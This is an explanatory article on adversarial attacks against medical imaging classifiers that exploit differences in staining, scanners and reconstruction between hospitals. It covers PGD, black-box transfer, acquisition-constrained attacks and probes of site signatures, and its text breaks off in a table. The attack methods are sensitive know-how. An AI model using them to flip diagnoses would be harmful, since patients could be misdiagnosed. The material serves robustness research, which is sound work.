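# Adversarial examples that exploit differences between imaging sites in medical deep learning

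## How imaging sites differ, and what an adversarial example is

Deep learning models for medical imaging are neural networks that learn from labelled images to predict a diagnosis, such as whether a chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart or a slice of lymph node contains cancer. The pixel values they work on depend on the patient's body and on the equipment and procedures used to make the image. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, although the correct answer has not changed. The security question is whether someone could use a model's response to equipment and procedures to flip its diagnosis without changing the medical content of the image.

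### What a site does to an image

An imaging site is a hospital, laboratory or scanner installation whose images are produced in the same way. Acquisition covers every step in producing them: tissue preparation and staining, scanner, protocol, reconstruction and processing.

In pathology, the differences between sites are easy to see. Laboratories stain thin slices of tissue with two dyes, haematoxylin (blue-purple, mostly in the cell nuclei) and eosin (pink), together called H&E, and then scan the glass slide. Staining recipes vary between laboratories. *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models* (Ochi, Komura and colleagues, 2024) describes a reference collection of 46 tissue types stained with 13 recipes. Most recipes kept the slide in haematoxylin for between half a minute and an hour, and two left it overnight as a deliberate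 extreme. The researchers could not stain one slice in two ways, so they used neighbouring slices, which differ slightly in shape. Scanners allow a cleaner comparison because the same slide can be scanned on several machines. For *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) put the same 48 slides through five scanners and cut out 480 matching regions, each showing identical cells in five versions that differ in colour, contrast and texture.

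The staining part of this has a simple mathematical form. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, take the optical density of each pixel (the negative logarithm of its brightness relative to the light source) and write it as

$$OD \approx i_H s_H + i_E s_E + i_R s_R$$

where $s_H$ and $s_E$ are the colours of the two dyes, $i_H$ and $i_E$ are the amounts of dye at that pixel, and the last term takes up whatever the dyes do not explain. Anyone who swaps in another laboratory's dye colours, or rescales the amounts, gets roughly the picture that laboratory would have produced from the same tissue. Only roughly, because real differences in preparation can also disturb the visible structure of the tissue, and the simulation leaves that out.

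People who compile public collections of chest X-rays commonly compress the images to fewer shades of grey to save space, which can hide faint signs of disease. Radiologists instead take the uncompressed image and stretch the range of greys that interests them, which is called windowing. *WindowNet* (Wollek, Hyska and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that learns its own window settings. The network reached an average AUC of 0.812, against 0.759 for a common architecture without windowing. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The patients were the same, but the two networks differ in design, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of grey levels alone.

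A CT scanner measures how the body absorbs X-rays from many angles, and software turns the measurements into a picture with a filter called a kernel. A hard kernel gives finer detail and more noise, a soft one less of both. Software can apply both to a single scan. The image pairs in *Harmonizing the National Lung Screening Trial* (2026) match pixel for pixel and still differ in lung texture, enough to influence measures of emphysema, a destruction of lung tissue. In the prospective study *The Impact of CT Reconstruction Parameters on Emphysema Index Quantification* (2026), density readings came out between −1,042 and −1,046 Hounsfield units with two high-resolution kernels and between −990 and −998 with two standard ones. (On the Hounsfield scale water is 0 and air about −1,000.)

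MRI lacks even such a fixed scale. The operator sets an echo time, a repetition time and a flip angle, which govern when the scanner records the signal, how often it excites the tissue and how strongly. Changing any of them changes how bright one tissue looks relative to another. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, point out that all three differ between the GE and Siemens scans in a breast MRI collection. They suspect that such settings caused the performance losses they measured across manufacturers, which were on average largest for MRI and smallest for CT.

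Domain shift is any difference between a model's training images and the images it later receives. Here a change of site causes it. Acquisition also leaves traces that reveal an image's origin, which together form a site signature. The traces can be in the pixels or in the features, the numbers that a network computes from the pixels on its way to an answer. Ryu and colleagues looked for a signature by passing their patches through a network trained only on everyday photographs. The five scanners overlapped heavily when all the patches were plotted together, but were easy to tell apart when each patch was compared with the same tissue scanned on one reference scanner. The signature was small compared with the ordinary variation between tissues, and detecting it required paired scans, which a model in a clinic does not receive.

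A signature becomes a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. If one hospital supplies most of the cancer slides in a training set and another supplies most of the healthy ones, a network can score well by recognising the scanner.

### Altering an image on purpose

Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a model $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its learned parameters. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's prediction departs from $y$. In the standard formulation, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

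$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any single pixel. In an image with 256 grey levels, a budget of 2/255 allows each pixel to become up to two levels lighter or darker, which few people would notice.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the usual way to solve this.

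1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, which tells whether brightening or darkening that pixel raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises it.
4. Pull any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit (the "projection").
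5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising. Careful testers restart from several random points and keep the worst result.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y)\right)$$

A single large step gives an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum of the loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of a few handwritten digits and small photographs. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that rare points with higher loss might exist. A model that withstands PGD has therefore passed a hard test but has not been proven robust. Developers also use PGD as a defense. In adversarial training, they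 run the attack during training and fit the model to the images it produces.

In medicine, the budget is meant to ensure that a change is too small to alter the correct diagnosis. It has little to do with the changes scanners produce. If a range of 1,500 Hounsfield units is mapped onto the scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 2/255 is about 12 units per pixel. The change of kernel described above moved density readings by 45 to 55 units, so an ordinary reconstruction setting can fall well outside the budget. Most of the patterns PGD finds within the budget are probably ones that no scanner would produce. An acquisition-constrained attack replaces the budget with a limit that allows only changes a scanner, protocol or staining process could make.

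PGD also needs the gradient, so the attacker must have the model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and gives worst-case testing as the main reason to study such attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to submit images and see the model's outputs. This can be enough, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a surrogate, a separate model for the same task, run PGD on it, and submit the altered image to the target model. If the image fools the target too, the attack has transferred. Researchers have traced transfer partly to different networks learning overlapping boundaries between the classes.

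### Accident, attack and forgery

A model can do badly at a new hospital without anyone attacking it, and NIST leaves such failures out of its taxonomy. They concern the average error over the new site's images, whereas an attack concerns the maximum error over all permitted changes to one image. The average does not determine the maximum, so a model could lose hardly any accuracy across ten hospitals and still have, for nearly every patient, some faint pattern that flips its answer when added to the image.

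In an early medical experiment, *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) compared adversarial changes with random noise matched for structural similarity to the original image. One skin-lesion classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to 76% under the noise, but to 63% on average under the attacks. Weakness to adversarial changes also doesn't imply weakness to ordinary image changes. A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label but that a very small, well-chosen change can reverse. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), which measures the two weaknesses separately, cautions that such features need not be brittle under blur, compression or a change of contrast. In this literature, "robust" can refer to resistance to either adversarial or ordinary changes, and *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for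 CT protocol optimization* (2026) acknowledges that definitions vary widely.

Forging a scan, by painting in a tumour or erasing one, is different from attacking the model. The forged scan would mislead a radiologist too, and a model that reports the painted tumour has read the image correctly. Robustness training doesn't help, because the fault lies with whoever let the file be changed. The literature does not always distinguish forgery from attacks on the model. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes among adversarial attacks a pair of generative networks that synthesise plausible mammograms to induce a wrong diagnosis of breast cancer. This is forgery only if the networks redraw the lesion itself rather than something incidental to it.

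A workable test is to show the original and the altered image to a competent reader who does not know which is which. If the reader gives the same diagnosis for both and the model does not, the altered image is an adversarial example.

Acquisition settings can create borderline cases, though, because they can hide signs of disease. Coarse grey levels can hide a subtle finding, and a soft kernel smooths lung texture. An attacker could make a faint nodule disappear by choosing such a setting, without editing the image directly. An acquisition-constrained attack therefore has to produce an image that a real scanner could have made, and someone has to check that the disease is still readable in it.

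### Three ways for site differences to enter an attack

They can be the change itself. The attacker then gives up on free pixel noise and searches over the settings $\varphi$ of some transformation $T$, such as the staining model above:

$$\max_{\varphi \in \Phi} L(f_\theta(T_\varphi(x)),\, y)$$

with $\Phi$ the range of settings found at real sites. This costs the attacker a great deal of freedom. A colour patch of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has over three million values to adjust, and the staining model has fewer than ten. In return, the result looks like an ordinary slide from somewhere else, and with so few settings an attacker who can query the model might manage by trial and error, without any gradient. Attacks of this general type exist outside pathology: one that Dong and colleagues describe alters the parameters with which software reconstructs an ultrasound image. On the defence side,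 *PhaseAT* (2026) argues that the changes used in adversarial training must likewise reflect shifts that occur in clinics.

The target model can also learn site differences as a shortcut. If a network treats traces of a scanner as evidence of cancer, an attacker can alter those traces without changing anything a pathologist would look at. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) argues that a model that relies on non-causal features is vulnerable to both distribution shift and manipulation. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it does not establish how much easier a shortcut makes an attack. An attack through acquisition does not need a shortcut. For example, a change of stain can fool a model that has no shortcut by moving the image outside the range it was trained on. Ordinary pixel noise can also exploit a scanner shortcut without resembling the effects of any scanner.

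Finally, site differences can hinder an attacker. An attacker with one hospital's images trains a surrogate model on them, while the target model may have learned from other hospitals' images. NIST lists access to data distributed identically to the training data as a common assumption of attacks with partial knowledge, and a difference in site breaks that assumption. The two models may then rely on different features, so fewer of the images altered to fool the surrogate would also fool the target. The reduction is hard to predict because both models may well have learned from the same public collections.

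Few studies have tested any of this directly on real data from several hospitals. Dong and colleagues tabulate more than fifty studies of attacks on medical images by task, attacker's knowledge, method and type of image, but their table does not record whether the attacker and target used data from different hospitals. This suggests that the field did not keep track of the question, though it does not prove that nobody ran the experiment. More often, researchers treat vulnerability to adversarial attack and to distribution shift as separate problems. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, for instance, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers of mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound images against each one separately.

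## Theory: why a model that relies on site cues can be steered by them

### Two sets of permitted changes

Write an image as $x = A(c, \varphi)$, where $c$ is the medical content (the tissue or anatomy in front of the machine), $\varphi$ stands for the acquisition settings, and $A$ is the process that turns the two into pixels. An attacker with a pixel budget can reach the images in

$$P_\varepsilon(x) = \{x + \delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

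and an attacker who must stay within realistic acquisition can reach those in

$$Q(c) = \{A(c, \varphi) : \varphi \in \Phi\}$$

with $\Phi$ again the range of settings found at real sites.

Neither set contains the other. Suppose sites differ only in brightness, each adding a constant of up to ten grey levels to every pixel. With a budget of two levels, an image brightened by ten levels belongs to $Q$ but lies far outside $P$. A faint checkerboard that raises and lowers alternate pixels by two levels belongs to $P$, but no brightness setting produces it. The sets overlap, since an image brightened by one or two levels belongs to both. Adding more settings enlarges $Q$ but changes this little, because there are still far fewer settings than pixel values. Random sensor noise could in principle produce the checkerboard, so $Q$ has to exclude images that are possible but extremely improbable.

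Oala, Aversa and colleagues wrote out part of $A$ for light microscopy in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (2022). Their version applies seven steps to the raw sensor reading, including white balance, sharpening and denoising. They call a processed image physically faithful if the processing could have produced it from some raw reading, and they point out that adding noise to a finished image may violate this condition. For an attack, the raw reading must also come from the same patient.

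The choice of set changes the results. Oala and colleagues trained a white blood cell classifier on images from one of twelve processing pipelines and tested it on the others. Average accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.80, although one pipeline caused a severe drop. Under a benchmark of generic corruptions, such as blur and noise applied to the finished image, it fell to 0.55. The researchers acknowledge that the two tests are not strictly comparable. They also ran something close to an acquisition-constrained attack, using gradients to search for the processing settings that reduced accuracy most, with a penalty to keep the images close to the originals. At one strength of the penalty, changes to the blur settings altered the images almost twice as much as changes to the black level (a constant subtracted from the sensor reading), but the drop in accuracy was about a third smaller. Pixel distance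 is therefore a poor guide to how much a change will reduce accuracy. The search looked for one bad configuration for the whole dataset, whereas an attacker could pick a different one for each image and should reduce accuracy at least as much.

Synthetic changes can also understate the danger. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested 15 pre-trained networks on blood-cell images from four public collections. They fitted a simple classifier on each network's features using one collection and applied it to the other three. The macro-F1 score (an accuracy measure that weights every cell type equally) was at least 0.98 on the collection used for fitting and dropped by 34 to 72% on the others. DinoBloom, a network built for blood cells, was barely affected by simulated stain changes but still failed badly on images from a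 different scanner. The collections also differ in patients and preparation, so the scanner may not be the only cause. Even so, simulating $Q$ with a few colour transformations may miss the changes that reduce accuracy.

When nobody can write $A$ down, a network can learn it from examples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes using such "models of natural variation" to replace pixel budgets in training. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) uses a generative model to redraw a chest X-ray or mammogram as if another scanner had made it, and reports that the redrawn images track real performance losses better than simple changes of contrast or rotation. The generative model only "largely" preserves the patient's anatomy, which may be good enough for a stress test but not for an attack.

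### A model with two inputs

Take an invented classifier that reduces each image to two numbers between −1 and 1: $b$, how strongly the tissue looks diseased, and $s$, a site cue such as the tint of the stain. A positive score means cancer. The first model computes

$$\text{score} = b + 1.5s$$

A clear cancer with $b = 1$ scores 2.5 when $s = 1$. Change the tint until $s = -1$ and the score becomes −0.5, so the model now reports no cancer although the tissue is the same. The second model computes

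$$\text{score} = 2b + 0.5s$$

and gives this patient 2.5 and 1.5, cancer both times. In general, with weights $w_b$ and $w_s$, an attacker who controls the full range of $s$ can flip a cancer image exactly when $w_s > w_b\, b$. The first model fails this test for every possible patient, the second only for those with $b$ below 0.25.

Both models give the original image a score of 2.5, and they also agree on a healthy patient with $b = s = -1$. If cancer and tint always went together in the test set, ordinary testing could not distinguish the two models.

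How far the attacker can shift $s$ matters as much as the model's weights. If differences between real laboratories could lower $s$ only to −0.5, the first model would still score 0.25 and report the cancer. Its prediction changes only when $s$ falls below $-2/3$.

Now suppose the attacker has a small pixel budget instead of control over the stain. The tint covers the whole image and is much larger than the budget, so assume the attacker can shift $s$ by only 0.1. If the first model, which depends on the site, computes $b$ from large shapes that the attacker can barely change, its score drops only from 2.5 to 2.35 and it withstands the attack. Suppose the second model, which nearly ignores the site, computes $b$ from fine texture, and the attacker can push $b$ from 1 to −0.5 with the same budget. Its score drops to −0.5, so it fails.

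Real networks have thousands of features, but a sum of this kind is a fair first approximation to how some of them respond to a scanner. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) plotted features of the same tissue from several scanners and found clouds of similar shape that appeared shifted relative to one another. If a scanner adds a fixed offset $d$ to the features $h$, and the last layer computes $w \cdot h$, then every patient's score moves by the same amount, $w \cdot d$. The scores move whenever $d$ has a component along $w$, the direction the model uses to detect disease, even if the model has learned no shortcut.

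The approximation has limits. Sharma and Tapadiva also found that the main measurable effect of a new collection was a shift in feature averages, but re-centring and rescaling the features to undo it raised macro-F1 by only 0.059 on average, which was small compared with the losses. According to the pathology study, too, correcting the shift takes deep changes to the network.

### Where the weight on the site comes from

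A model like the first one can result from sensible learning on pooled data. Suppose a disease looks the same at every hospital but is more common at some of them, and the image reveals the hospital $h$. The best possible prediction then follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{disease} \mid c, h)}{P(\text{healthy} \mid c, h)} = \log \frac{p(c \mid \text{disease})}{p(c \mid \text{healthy})} + \log \frac{\pi_h}{1 - \pi_h}$$

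where $\pi_h$ is the share of patients at hospital $h$ who have the disease. This is the two-input model again, with evidence from the body in one term and evidence from the site in the other.

The second term can be large. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists how common each finding is in four public chest X-ray collections. Effusion, fluid around the lungs, appears in 40.28% of CheXpert's images and 5.99% of PadChest's, so the odds of effusion before anyone looks at the lungs differ by a factor of more than ten. If what is visible in the chest favours effusion by five to one, the ideal model gives it a probability of 77% in a CheXpert image and 24% in a PadChest image. Someone who could make the CheXpert image pass for a PadChest image would flip the result. If the visible evidence favours effusion by a hundred to one, the probabilities are 99% and 86% and the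 flip fails, so the patients most exposed are those whose disease is hard to see.

Compton and colleagues looked for this behaviour in trained networks. For each of nine labels, they trained one network on images from one hospital and another on those images plus images from a second hospital, then tested both networks on patients from both hospitals. They split the test patients into four groups by hospital and diagnosis and recorded the accuracy of the worst group. That accuracy fell in 47 of 108 comparisons when the second hospital's images were added, even though the test included patients from that hospital. A model that uses the hospital as a shortcut should improve on patients who fit the pattern (ill at the hospital with more disease, healthy at the other) and get worse on the rest. Both happened in 37 of the 47 comparisons. Results worsened far more often for pneumonia, which was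 hard for the networks to detect, than for an enlarged heart, which was easier, as expected from the formula. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital, but it does not show that anyone could steer them, because the researchers never changed the hospital cue in an individual image.

Training itself may increase a model's reliance on site cues. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, favours the shortcut in an artificial task called XOR. The true label in this task depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input alone predicts it, but a shortcut can. Diagnosis from tissue may be similar because it combines many weak signs, but the proof doesn't extend to hospital images.

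### Non-robust features

The best-known theory of adversarial examples concerns a wider class of patterns than site cues. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has done the worst that a set $\Delta$ allows:

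$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition. Ordinary training rewards usefulness alone, so a network will pick up both sorts.

The definition leaves $\Delta$ open, so the same site cue can be robust under one choice of $\Delta$ and non-robust under another. Suppose a stain tint twenty grey levels strong correlates with cancer in the training data. If $\Delta$ allows changes of at most two levels per pixel, none of them can reverse the tint, so it counts as robust. If $\Delta$ instead contains the changes that other laboratories' stains would make, the tint is non-robust. A fine texture can be non-robust under the first choice and robust under the second. The term "robust feature" therefore means little unless $\Delta$ is specified, and nearly all the experiments use small pixel changes.

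To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and added a tiny perturbation to each that made a trained network assign it to a randomly chosen wrong class. They then relabelled each photograph with that class, so a slightly altered dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures had to learn the classes from the perturbations, yet it correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training.

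*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* repeats this with five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, covering tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices of organs and breast ultrasound. For each task, the researchers trained a network and kept the training images it classified correctly. They perturbed each image towards a randomly chosen class, by at most 4/255 per pixel, and relabelled it with that class. Then they trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on unperturbed ones. The new network beat guessing on all five tasks. Its balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) was 59.24% on the tissue slides (PathMNIST), where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

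To see how networks perform without such features, the researchers also trained some with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network for changing its prediction when an attacker perturbs the image. They compared these with ordinary networks on clean images, on artificially corrupted images (blur, noise, changed contrast, JPEG compression and others) and under AutoAttack, a strong battery of attacks. Balanced accuracy for the tissue slides and the retinal scans (OctMNIST) was as follows.

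| Task and training | Clean images | Corrupted images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% | 0% |
| PathMNIST, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST, ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% | 0% |
| OctMNIST, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

Adversarial training lowered performance on clean images by more than ten points in both tasks. It raised performance on corrupted images by far more, except on chest X-rays, where there was no gain. Doubling the perturbation budget to 8/255 did not change the overall pattern.

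It is uncertain how far this carries over to hospitals. The images were 32 by 32 pixels, too coarse to show most of the fine grain that distinguishes one scanner from another. The corruptions were artificial, and the researchers call for a test on independently collected data. They also didn't train the ordinary networks on corrupted images, which could have narrowed the gap. Blur and added noise affect images of sick and healthy patients alike, so they make a cue harder to detect, whereas moving a model to another hospital can make the cue suggest the wrong diagnosis.

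### From fragile to easy to attack

Counting can prove part of the claim that a model which fails at a new hospital is easy to attack. Suppose a model diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly from scanner A and 70 of the same 100 from scanner B. Then at least 20 patients were diagnosed correctly from scanner A and incorrectly from scanner B, though only the scanner changed. As long as the disease is still readable in those patients' scanner B images, each of these images is in $Q$ and defeats the model without any search for an adversarial example.

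The argument requires scans of the same patients on both scanners. Most comparisons between hospitals involve different patients, and accuracy may then fall because the second hospital sees milder disease or labels it differently. An attacker usually has only a file and cannot rescan the patient, so he must imitate scanner B in software. A convincing imitation could plausibly fool the model as the real scanner does, but this is unproven, and DinoBloom's insensitivity to simulated stains is a reason to doubt it.

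The inference is even weaker for small pixel changes. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) analysed a linear model with core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which only correlate with it. They showed that the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$ acts as a penalty on the size of the weights, $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $q$ depends on how the budget is measured. If the budget limits the total (Euclidean) size of the change, the penalty is based on the Euclidean length of the weight vector. Weights of (1, 0) have length 1, while (½, ½) has length 0.71, so a model does better to rely partly on the spurious feature, which forces the attacker to spread the change across both features. If the budget limits each feature separately, as in PGD with a per-pixel limit, the penalty is based on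 the sum of the weights' absolute values. This is 1 for both vectors, so the advantage disappears unless the spurious feature has a larger scale and needs less weight for the same effect. Adversarial training would therefore encourage a model to use large-scale features such as stain tints and reconstruction kernels, whose effects can exceed a typical budget.

Moayeri and colleagues then added a cue to CIFAR-10 by tinting most pictures of five classes slightly red and most pictures of the other five slightly green. The more reliable the tint, the better the trained network resisted attack, as long as the test pictures kept the same tints. A tint is about the closest thing in ordinary photographs to a staining difference. The network relied on a cue that a change of laboratory would reverse, and this reliance made it harder to fool with small perturbations.

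The same work qualifies the MedMNIST result. Across twenty adversarially trained networks, accuracy on corrupted photographs kept pace with accuracy on clean ones, but accuracy on ObjectNet fell further behind. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, which breaks the usual link between object and background. Better scores under blur and noise therefore don't establish that adversarial training has removed a hospital shortcut, and the training could have strengthened one.

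Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that the effect can go either way. In their model each feature has a separability $m$, meaning how far apart it sets the two classes relative to its spread. With $m_1$ for the true feature, $m_2$ for the spurious one and $\tau$ for the relative weight on the latter, accuracy for patients whose cue contradicts their diagnosis is

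$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \mathrm{erf}\,\frac{m_1 - \tau m_2}{\sqrt{2(m_1 + \tau^2 m_2)}}\right)$$

which drops below one half once $\tau m_2$ exceeds $m_1$. Training on images perturbed within a per-feature limit reduced reliance on the cue when its correlation with the label was moderate. When the correlation was extreme, it helped only if the true feature was the easier of the two to separate. They checked this on synthetic data alone. If it holds for hospitals, adversarial training would be least dependable where nearly all the cancers come from one site and the disease is subtle.

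A successful pixel attack on a medical model is also weak evidence that the model uses site cues, because the attack could succeed for other reasons. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are small fragments of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless patterns in the dataset, which would include site cues. In pathology, such a fragment could be the fine texture of a nucleus. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes vulnerability to networks storing more features than they have dimensions, which lets many small perturbations add up. In the small artificial networks it studied, those that stored more features per dimension were more vulnerable, even without a dataset artefact. Ilyas and colleagues did not claim to rule out other causes.

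*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting attacks by cause. The researchers attack one network and pass the altered image to four others that differ only in their random starting point. If those networks also change their predictions, the perturbation has altered a pattern in the data. If they don't, it exploits a quirk of the attacked network, which the paper calls an adversarial bug. On small photographs, a sizeable share of the successful attacks at the lowest perturbation budgets were bugs, but attacks that altered patterns in the data became predominant as the budget grew.

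That method can't distinguish a site cue from a sign of disease, since both are patterns in the data. A modified version could do so by training some networks on pooled hospitals where site predicts diagnosis, and others on the same hospitals with the prevalences reversed. A perturbation that works through a site cue should push the two groups of networks in opposite directions, while one that works through nuclear texture should push them the same way. The relabelling experiment could be adapted similarly, by building the mislabelled training set from pooled hospitals and testing the new network at a hospital where the link between site and diagnosis is reversed. A network that learned signs of disease should still do better than chance there, while one that learned site cues should do worse than chance.

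## Observation: how much of the hospital models read from an image

A network can hold information about the hospital without using it for the diagnosis. In the two-input model above, the network could compute the tint $s$ but give it a weight $w_s$ of zero. Researchers use a probe to test whether a network encodes the site. They freeze the network, pass images from known hospitals through it, and train a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, to name the hospital from the features. If the probe does much better than guessing on new images, the features contain information about the hospital. A site cue is useful to an attacker only if it affects the diagnosis, which is harder to establish because it depends on what the network would have answered if only the site information had been different.

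### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. They trained a network to name the source, and it was right for 99.95% of new NIH images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.59% of those from Indiana. Part of the cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, and which often differs between hospitals. The network didn't seem to need it. In a sample of NIH images, on average 36 of the 49 squares of a grid laid over the image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. (In a network of this kind, the value for one square also depends on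 a wide area around it, so the signature may be less evenly spread than that suggests.)

One hospital can contain several imaging sites. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency department's with no errors in 6,254 images. The researchers later discovered that the two departments had portable machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted.

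*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) examined pathology slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive to which many hospitals have contributed. For each of six cancers, the researchers trained a network to identify the contributing hospital, and the average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. Differences between the hospitals' patients are unlikely to be the main explanation, because a model that received only clinical characteristics reached an average AUC of 0.623. The researchers also added an artificial staining flaw to some slides from a single hospital, and a network could pick these out about as well as it could pick out real hospitals. They concluded that preparation and scanning account for most of a hospital's signature.

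The hospital's signature remained in the images after stain normalisation, which corrects colour differences. With every method tested, the average AUC for identifying the hospital stayed above 0.85, and texture measures still differed strongly between hospitals. An attacker who swaps in another laboratory's dye colours would therefore probably leave part of the original signature in place.

*Biased data, biased AI* compares two networks of identical structure on 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. It reports 70% accuracy in identifying the institution from the features of a network trained on non-medical images, and more than 86% from those of a network trained to classify cancers in TCGA. The difference is consistent with the second network having learned site cues during its cancer training, although training on any tissue slides might have had the same effect.

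Pathology research has since moved largely to foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on huge numbers of images, mostly without diagnostic labels, to produce features that can be reused for many tasks. Larger training sets have not removed the hospital signature. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, tested 20 foundation models on tissue from 34 medical centres and found robustness deficits in all of them. According to the Berlin institute BIFOLD, where part of the team works, a probe could identify the hospital from the features with 88 to 98% accuracy. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692). But *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) cites studies in which the features reflected centre and scanner more strongly than biology, regardless of the training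 data. The two findings are compatible, since more data helps but nobody has yet used enough of it, or the right kind, to solve the problem.

A probe can also appear to detect the hospital by recognising individual patients or slides. For *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) cut 2,770 patches from nine prostate biopsy slides, each from a different patient and all from one Dutch institution, Radboud. Using features from seven foundation models, a probe identified the slide a patch came from in 81 to 90% of cases, compared with 11% by chance, and accuracy stayed high in greyscale. Since all the slides came from the same hospital, the probe must have relied on the patient's tissue or on some peculiarity of the individual slide. A hospital probe trained and tested on patches from the same slides could therefore do well without any hospital signature, so a fair test has to use new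 patients, as Zech and colleagues did for NIH and Mount Sinai.

### The Robustness Index

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) proposed the Robustness Index to measure how prominent the site is compared with the disease, which probe accuracy doesn't measure. They applied the index to ten public foundation models.

1. They chose five cancers (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach) and five centres from TCGA, so that each cancer came from several centres and each centre had supplied several cancers. For each of the 20 available combinations they took ten slides and ten patches per slide, 2,000 patches in all.
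2. They passed every patch through the model and kept its feature vector.
3. For each patch they found the 50 patches with the most similar vectors, judged by the angle between them.
4. They counted how many of these neighbours showed the same cancer and how many came from the same centre.
5. They added up both counts over all patches and divided the cancer total by the centre total.

In symbols, with $y$ for the cancer, $c$ for the centre and $k = 50$,

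$$R_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(y_{ij} = y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(c_{ij} = c_i)}$$

where $y_{ij}$ and $c_{ij}$ belong to the $j$-th neighbour of patch $i$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the equation in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the average patch had 30 neighbours with the same cancer and 40 from the same centre, the index would be 0.75.

The table gives the index for six of the models and the accuracy of logistic regression in predicting the cancer and the centre. The accuracies for the two Virchow models are based on a shortened version of their features.

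| Model | Robustness Index | Cancer named correctly | Centre named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
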